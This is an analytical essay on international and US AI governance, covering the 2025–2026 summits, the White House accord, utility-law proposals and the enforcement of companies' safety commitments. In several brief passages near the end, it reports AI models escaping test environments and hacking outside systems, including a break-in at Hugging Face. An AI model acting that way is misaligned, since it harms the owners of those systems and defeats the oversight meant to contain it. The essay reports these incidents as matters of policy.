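France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) dealt mostly with access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Participants praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. They singled out the risk to the integrity of information but did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm.

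In Paris, founding members launched a platform to support "public interest AI", with help for open data, computing power and training. Whereas the phrase had justified control over a private business in *Munn*, here it described projects that governments and foundations would fund, so it gave companies such as OpenAI no new duties.

Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories of the summit statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, while US Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A week before the summit, EU officials had submitted the statement for approval as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, according to the Council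 of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The next summit met in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted its declaration. Bhavsar (2026) reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that Britain also endorsed it. The declaration groups its principles under seven headings called chakras, among them access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. It refers to "security" and "trust" but hardly uses the words "risk" and "safety".

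| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 88 countries and international organisations |
| United States and Britain | Both | Neither | Both |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main subject | Safety of frontier models | Access, jobs, sustainability | Access, growth, skills |
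| Catastrophic harm | Possible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Role of companies | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Earlier voluntary commitments noted | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |

MeriTalk noted that the emphasis on voluntary measures matched the Trump administration's position. The American delegation had not moved closer to the other governments' views. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the delegation's themes, and the delegation's leader, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States refused one text and a year later endorsed another closer to its own view, so the longer list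 of endorsers is poor evidence of stronger agreement.

American pressure explains only part of the change. France had planned a summit about investment and access before Trump took office, and India wanted developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. Each host chose its summit's subject, as Britain had done in 2023.

Companies also promised less in New Delhi. In Seoul they had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. The New Delhi commitments were to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages.

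In September 2026 the G20, a group of the largest economies, went further in the same direction. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which its members agreed at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, opened by promising higher productivity and industrial growth. Members favoured existing regulators over new AI agencies, though TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that major differences over safety and oversight remained. China and Russia backed the compact, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

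Ten weeks later, governments used the word "risks" again. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they described the risks of frontier models as inherently global and said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories added safety to the agenda of the previous two years but still wanted AI to be useful and widely available. The timing suggests that events drove the change. AI systems had hacked outside computers in the months before November, whereas earlier declarations had not kept safety on the agenda in New Delhi.

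### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The summits had no permanent organisation behind them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create two bodies that would last longer. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

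Neither body can make rules, but the United States still voted against the panel's members when the assembly appointed them in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, and Paraguay was the only other country opposed. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The panel could still influence law as the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley did, by giving legislators an agreed account of the dangers.

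Britain has proposed a more specific text. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control.

Disclosure and independent checks are easier to turn into law than most of the promises made in Paris or New Delhi, because officials can verify whether a company reported an incident. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members endorsed a light-touch approach in September 2026. Burnham will need to persuade Washington or accept weaker wording.

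### The White House accord

President Trump met the heads of the leading American AI companies on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration also called it a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported. It fits on one page and has four parts:

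- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- oversight staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into technical systems
- assessment by outside evaluators
- an independent committee of the board that reviews reports on the company's controls

The accord is narrower than the eight commitments of 2023, which included research on bias and labels for AI-made images. It deals with how a company supervises itself. Companies already use board committees and outside auditors to check the accounts that managers prepare. Financial auditors, however, work from standards that regulators and courts recognise, and no such standards for AI controls existed in September.

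Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, opponents blocked a bill that would have made review of frontier models mandatory. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed up to. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as already a success, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which partly supports Zuckerberg and Amodei, but it commits nobody to passing any.

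AT&T made its promises in 1913 to settle an antitrust suit, and the attorney general could have gone back to court. In 2026 the president who obtained the promises was also the main opponent of a law that could replace them. The AI companies had other reasons to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know that somebody was checking the models. The companies may also have expected a later Congress to be less friendly.

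The administration made the accord more specific on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before it is settled what they should measure. Still, the specific tasks and dates make it possible to tell whether a company has complied, which was hard with most of the earlier promises.

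Early signs suggest that the accord has changed what directors expect. By November the accountancy firm EY had published a guide for them, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026). EY sells advice on this subject, so the guide is better evidence of a new market for that advice than of a change in how directors act.

### "Super Intelligence"

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump has since called people who keep using the old term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

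The order changed no legal definition because a president can tell federal officials which terms to use, but only Congress can amend a statute. The order therefore applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and leaves existing regulations, contracts and grants as they are. It uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever already counted as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which includes programs that recommend films.

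Congress took that section's definition almost exactly from the OECD's 2019 recommendation. The administration rejects global governance of AI, but its new name applies to a category that an international organisation drafted.

The order could still have legal effects because it gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to statutes that mention AI (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*). If Congress adopted a narrower or wider definition, programmes that depend on the current one, such as federal research on AI, might cover different systems. Wiley's lawyers also expect problems if federal terms differ from those in state laws and industry standards.

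So far the main result has been inconsistent terminology. Giella found that the State Department described one project as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times later on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that, starting in 2027, Congress would not adopt the new term except for models close to real superintelligence.

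The new usage may make it harder to legislate about that technology. In the week of Giella's report, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A bill that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could now seem to cover every AI product in the country. Sanders also declared AI a "national emergency", but under the National Emergencies Act only the president can declare an emergency that makes emergency powers available.

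### Sitaraman's case for utility law

Congress could put AI companies in a legal category that carries duties, as the Hepburn Act did with pipeline companies. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest case for this. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Tejas Narechania of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that lawmakers should look at the structure of the industry as well as at what its products do.

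Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can supply. The second layer is cloud computing, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out processors in their data centres. The third is the models, which cost so much to train that few companies can compete at the frontier. The top layer is applications such as chatbots and coding tools. Many firms sell these, but they depend on the layers below.

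Some companies operate in several layers at once, which gives them a reason to treat their customers unfairly. For example, a cloud company that also sells its own model can charge a rival developer more for processors or make it wait for them, and the rival may have no other supplier. A small town with one railroad faced a similar problem in the 1880s.

The remedies come largely from the law of railroads, telephones and power companies:

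| Tool | How it might apply to AI | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | A cloud company may not also own a model that competes with its customers' | A clause in the Hepburn Act barred railroads from hauling most goods they had produced |
| Non-discrimination | Chip and cloud companies must serve similar customers on equal terms | Interstate Commerce Act |
| Interoperability | Customers can move data and software between clouds cheaply | AT&T's connection of independent telephone companies |
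| Public option | Government builds its own computing capacity and models | City-owned power plants |
| Conditions on subsidies | Chip makers that take public money must accept rules on competition | Railroad charters that gave land and limited fares |

To enact any of these, Congress would need to specify the duties and who enforces them. After *Olsen*, it would not first need to find that AI was affected with a public interest.

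The case for equal-access rules is strongest for cloud companies. A cloud company rents machines to almost anyone who pays and usually has no view on what its customers compute, so it resembles a common carrier more than Facebook or Google Search does. An equal-access rule would therefore have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Data centres are also slow and expensive to build, so customers who are treated unfairly cannot quickly turn to a new competitor.

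Separation would be hard to enforce even there. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court read the Hepburn Act's clause narrowly and let railroads carry coal that belonged to companies in which they held shares. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A ban on owning a competing model would not cover these investments unless Congress also included partial stakes.

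The case for regulating models this way is weaker. Several developers sell models of similar ability, and anyone can download others for free, so there is no natural monopoly like the one that justified protecting power companies. A duty to serve everybody could also conflict with safety, since a developer might need to refuse a customer who wants help with a cyberattack. Rules on what a model writes would face the problem that defeated Ohio's claim against Google. A rule that only stopped developers from overcharging or cutting off business customers who compete with them would avoid most of these objections.

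In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued for a public option, in which the government would build some AI capacity of its own so that it would not depend on a few contractors. Duball reported that after the White House accord Pascal, now at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the present race between developers could reduce the risks. A public model would not regulate or restrain private ones, but it would give officials their own expertise to judge companies' claims.

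### Thierer's case against control

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, has for three decades opposed regulating communications and computing companies as utilities, starting with the telephone. In *Unnatural Monopoly* (1994), he argued that government had created the Bell monopoly that utility law was meant to control, because officials approved mergers, discouraged what they saw as wasteful duplication and ran the whole network for a year during the First World War.

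*The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* (2013) applied the lesson to the internet. Thierer argued that social media markets change quickly, that users can switch services, and that utility status would protect the current leaders because they could afford to comply and could lobby the regulator. He also argued that the rules would intrude on the companies' freedom of speech.

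Thierer prefers to govern AI through existing laws, courts and agencies, along with voluntary standards. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023) opposes licensing powerful models or creating an international regulator. Enforcing such rules worldwide would require governments to monitor who owns powerful computers and what they do with them, and Thierer thinks this surveillance would be dangerous in itself. In 2024 Thierer proposed that Congress temporarily stop states from passing their own AI rules so that lawmakers could learn first.

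The history of utilities supports this argument. AT&T acquired its local monopolies with official approval, and Lyon and Wilson's estimates suggest that state regulation slowed the growth of electricity capacity. A licensing system for AI models could similarly protect today's leading AI companies, and its supporters have to explain how they would prevent this.

But AT&T's monopoly came from rules that kept rivals out or let it buy them, whereas separation and equal access make it easier for smaller companies to compete with a dominant one. Thierer's history is therefore a much better argument against licences and exclusive territories than against the main tools that Narechania and Sitaraman propose. The prediction of rapid change has also had mixed results. TikTok, which did not exist in 2013, became one of the largest social networks, but Facebook and YouTube kept their positions. Change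 is likely to be slower in chips and data centres, where a new competitor needs billions of dollars.

### The right to compute and priority for data centres

Some legislatures have passed declarations that limit regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, was the first of its kind. Legislators found that the state constitution's protection of property and free expression includes a fundamental right to own and use computing resources. Based on this finding, the act allows state and local governments to restrict lawful private use of computers only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

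The Montana act reverses the presumption in *Munn* that a statute is valid if some set of facts could justify it. Officials have to prove that a rule is necessary, not just reasonable. American courts usually reserve a test this strict for laws that restrict speech or discriminate by race.

Legislators listed several interests that count as compelling, including protecting people from fraud and harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Those exceptions cover many of the AI rules states have been passing. Operators must also write a risk-management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. The act would matter more if a city or agency tried to require licences for training models or cap computing power.

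Montana's act has two large gaps. Federal rules override state law, so the act could not stop Congress from restricting computing. An ordinary statute also cannot bind the legislature that passed it, so Montana's lawmakers could later enact a computing restriction and exempt it from the act's test. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed to close the second gap with an amendment to the state constitution, which would need the support of two-thirds of voters. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and companies, has adopted a model bill for other states.

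Other protections help data centre owners get permission to build. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from applying zoning and similar ordinances to certain large data centres that the state certifies, so local opponents can't use those rules to block them. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that qualify, for example by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or costing at least $500 million. Agencies must still follow environmental statutes, so the order can change their priorities and procedures but not the legal tests Congress set.

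France has a closer equivalent to Germany's renewable-energy clause. Under a 2023 law on green industry, the government can decree that an industrial project is of "major national interest". The state, rather than the mayor, then decides on the building permit. The decree can also declare that the project meets the public-interest condition for an exception to the ban on harming protected species, and opponents can dispute that finding only by challenging the decree itself. As in Germany, the developer must still satisfy the other conditions for an exception. In April 2024 the government introduced a bill to extend this status to very large data centres.

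In September 2024 British ministers classified data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The classification helps officials coordinate responses to cyberattacks and power cuts, but it did not change planning law. New regulations have since let developers of large sites ask for ministers, rather than the local council, to decide on their projects. Before those regulations, ministers had approved a data centre at Iver, west of London, on appeal. In January 2026, after campaigners sued, the government conceded that the approval was unlawful because of how it had handled the project's effect on the climate.

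American railroads also received help with land because they served the public, but they had to carry anyone's goods, and legislatures could limit their charges. The owner of a certified data centre in West Virginia can be exempt from local zoning and still choose which customers to rent its computers to, or use them all itself.

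## Whether AI companies kept their commitments and who can enforce them

Companies that train AI models have made many promises to the public, but nobody was responsible for checking them. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments it obtained in 2023, so outside researchers have relied on what the companies chose to publish.

### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept eight commitments. Seven companies accepted the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights. A company earned a point only if its own documents,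 published by the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. All four researchers then settled the rest together.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

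The sixteen companies did best on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Eight of them made no such models and got the points automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight protection as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure is possible, because the average cannot exceed 21% when only five of the sixteen companies scored any points and none of them scored above two-thirds.

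A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reason to keep the way they protect their model weights private. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, 34%, is more damaging, because a reward can't attract reports unless outsiders know about it.

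Some points were also easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Every company got the point for describing what its models can do, which companies would want to do anyway to sell them. The scores therefore measure how closely companies' visible conduct matched the text of the commitments, but not how much of that conduct the commitments caused.

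No comparable audit covers 2025 or 2026. After the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI, whose members include several of the companies, announced in *Building Momentum* that it would track promises made at all the summits.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments at the summit, and twenty had accepted them by December 2025. The first sixteen had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. A week after that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen had not fully met the promise. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of the twenty signatories still had none.

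METR also recorded what each framework contained. Fewer companies had met the substance of the promise than had published a document:

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| All of these | 6 |

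The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

METR's index of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Some omissions matter less because not all of these companies were competing to build the most powerful models. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, so it has to give the European Commission a framework even if it never publishes one.

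The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025. The deadline therefore probably helped, though companies could also expect the European and Californian rules.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%. The companies had never promised to meet aviation standards, so a low total does not prove that any of them broke a promise. But at Seoul they had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so it is more serious that every company scored below 25% on defining how much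 risk it would accept in terms outsiders can check.

### Changes to the frameworks

Companies have revised their frameworks often, in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| August 2025 | xAI | Dropped a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards |
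| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Allowed comparisons with rivals' risks to justify a release; removed some numerical thresholds; added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause if it could not control the risks; added regular risk reports and public goals |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began rewriting its framework and made monitoring compulsory for training its strongest models |

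The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) singles out OpenAI's clause about rivals as a way to lower its standards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have had similar provisions, and Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard can lead the rest to lower theirs. They also found that xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were applying what they had learned or abandoning their promises.

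Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February without that language, and Anthropic explained the change. The company kept its existing safeguards, but the stronger ones it had planned for later models, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, became recommendations for the whole industry.

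Anthropic (2026) argued that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

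Critics disagreed about whether this broke a promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the promise was always conditional, because a footnote in earlier versions had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival pulled ahead without equivalent ones. They concede that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers saw a breach, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But the text also contains a promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control, and Anthropic gave up much of the substance of what it had committed to.

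The replacement commitments are easier to check. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic also set a public goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as paying outsiders to look. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own results. It had also revised the policy four more times by July, according to its list of versions.

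OpenAI tightened its safety rules after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated it. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

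Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety evidence before advanced training runs continue. In November, four outside groups, including METR, began assessments inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. However, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

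*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause came on 30 November, nine months after the company withdrew its promise to pause. Amodei's essay explaining the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also set out principles for legislation. Evidently, neither the promise nor its withdrawal was a good guide to what the company would do. Competition best explains the weakening of the frameworks, and the break-in best explains OpenAI's tightening, though American regulators had also begun asking questions that summer.

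### Laws against misleading statements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because no outside body can make a company justify its decisions or face consequences. Rost's judgement is a little too bleak, because several older laws apply to companies' public statements on any subject.

The most obvious legal tool for enforcing a company's public commitments is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The agency has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company advertises that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test, the FTC could bring a case. If the company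 had said only that it "may consider" such a test, the statement would have misled few people.

Privacy promises are the best precedent for enforcing AI companies' commitments. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its promises about users' data. The settlement became a binding order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The FTC needed the order to get that penalty, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

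The FTC has begun to examine AI safety in the same way. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs models.

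A subpoena does not establish that a company deceived customers, and the FTC can close an inquiry without acting. Anthropic was fighting the same administration in court, so suspicion about the government's motives is natural, though OpenAI received a subpoena too.

State attorneys general enforce laws similar to those the FTC uses. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a company that sells AI to hospitals, over its claims about accuracy. That case and the FTC's earlier ones against AI firms concerned claims about what a product could do. A case against a company for breaking its own safety framework would be new.

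Even under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks, compliance can be disputed. Fortune reported in February 2026 that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models with greater autonomy. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was unclear what would count as a violation.

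### OpenAI's charitable purpose

OpenAI's 2015 declaration of its purpose has had more effect on the company than its safety framework. Its founders set it up as a charity to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can sue if it does not.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control over its commercial business. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. The restructuring it completed that October left the charity with about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint its directors. Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions. Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions,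 and the charity's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

Neither state had to sue, because the attorneys general could have blocked or delayed a deal that investors badly wanted. That power gave the company a reason to make commitments, much as the Justice Department's antitrust suit did for AT&T in 1913.

Elon Musk, who helped found and finance OpenAI, sued, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity for private gain. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to bring the case, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable purpose. The two attempts suggest that a public official who acts before a deal closes has a much better chance of success than a private person who sues years later.

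This route is not available against most AI companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter names a public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce that purpose, so the members of the public it is meant to help cannot.

### Contracts and securities law

A company's public promise is not usually a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. Musk's first suit against OpenAI, in 2024, relied partly on a "founding agreement", but OpenAI denied that any such contract existed and Musk withdrew the suit. A hospital or government department could avoid this problem by writing the developer's safety framework into its purchase contract. It could then claim damages or cancel the contract if the developer broke the framework.

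Securities law protects investors from false statements that would matter to someone deciding whether to buy. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. An investor could make a similar claim if a developer's share offering described safety tests it had not carried out and the shares fell when the truth came out. The share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning would make such claims more likely. But judges often dismiss suits over vague or aspirational statements, so "we take safety seriously" would be hard to sue over.

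| Law | Who can act | Use against AI developers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | FTC and state attorneys general | Subpoenas over safety; earlier cases over product claims |
| Charitable purpose | State attorneys general | Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring |
| Contract | The other party | Musk's 2024 claim, withdrawn; suits over safety frameworks only possible |
| Securities | Federal regulator and investors | Suits over safety frameworks only possible |

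### The European Commission's powers

In the EU, developers of models with "systemic risk" have duties under the AI Act whether or not they have signed or published any commitments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company for refusing to cooperate as well as for breaking the main rules, though the EU's highest court can cancel or change the fine.

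The Act also lets the Commission open talks with a company before ordering it to act. If the company volunteers to take particular measures, the Commission may make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

The first test may come soon. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Commission lacks authority over such cases because the Act exempts research, as The Next Web (2026) notes in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to address dangers arising from "the development" of a model as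 well as from its sale or use. The Commission's case would probably be stronger if the model involved was already on sale in Europe.

### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

The American government has also used a label with immediate legal consequences against a company that refused to give up its own limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department would accept no restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation bars a supplier from military contracts and can require other contractors to stop using the supplier's products in their military work.

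The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

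The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the California court focused on why the government had acted, while the Washington majority focused on whether the risk was real. Differences in the statutes' wording may also have mattered. The one in the California case refers to sabotage by "an adversary", which fits an American company poorly, while the other refers to sabotage by "any person".

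The majority's reasoning could apply to every developer that updates its models, since updates let a developer influence them. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to avoid public limits on how customers may use its products. Anthropic lost more by keeping a commitment than any company has lost in penalties for weakening one.

### Whether enforcement discourages promises

Some people object that if regulators punish broken promises, companies will promise less or stop making promises. Companies have become more careful. In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout much of its framework. Anthropic now keeps a separate document to meet its legal duties, and it calls the more ambitious goals in its roadmap "nonbinding". Companies similarly learned to write long, guarded privacy policies that were difficult to break.

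Williams and Freund argue that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. Under a law against deception, companies can still state ambitious goals. Anthropic, for example, can say what it thinks the whole industry should do, and separately what it will do itself, without misleading anyone. If enforcement eliminates promises that companies never meant to keep, customers and legislators lose very little, and they are less likely to think that someone has already dealt with the problem.

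The objection is stronger for promises that a company would have kept but cannot be sure of keeping, such as a research goal. A company that fears a lawsuit may not publish those, and outsiders would then know less about its plans. Regulators can make this less likely by acting only on statements of fact and firm promises, not on honest forecasts.

Legislators can also require companies to publish their commitments. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework, which they can keep vague but cannot withdraw, so what the law requires it to contain matters more than the penalty. The EU can accept binding offers from companies it is investigating, which gives them a reason to be specific, because a precise promise can end the investigation.
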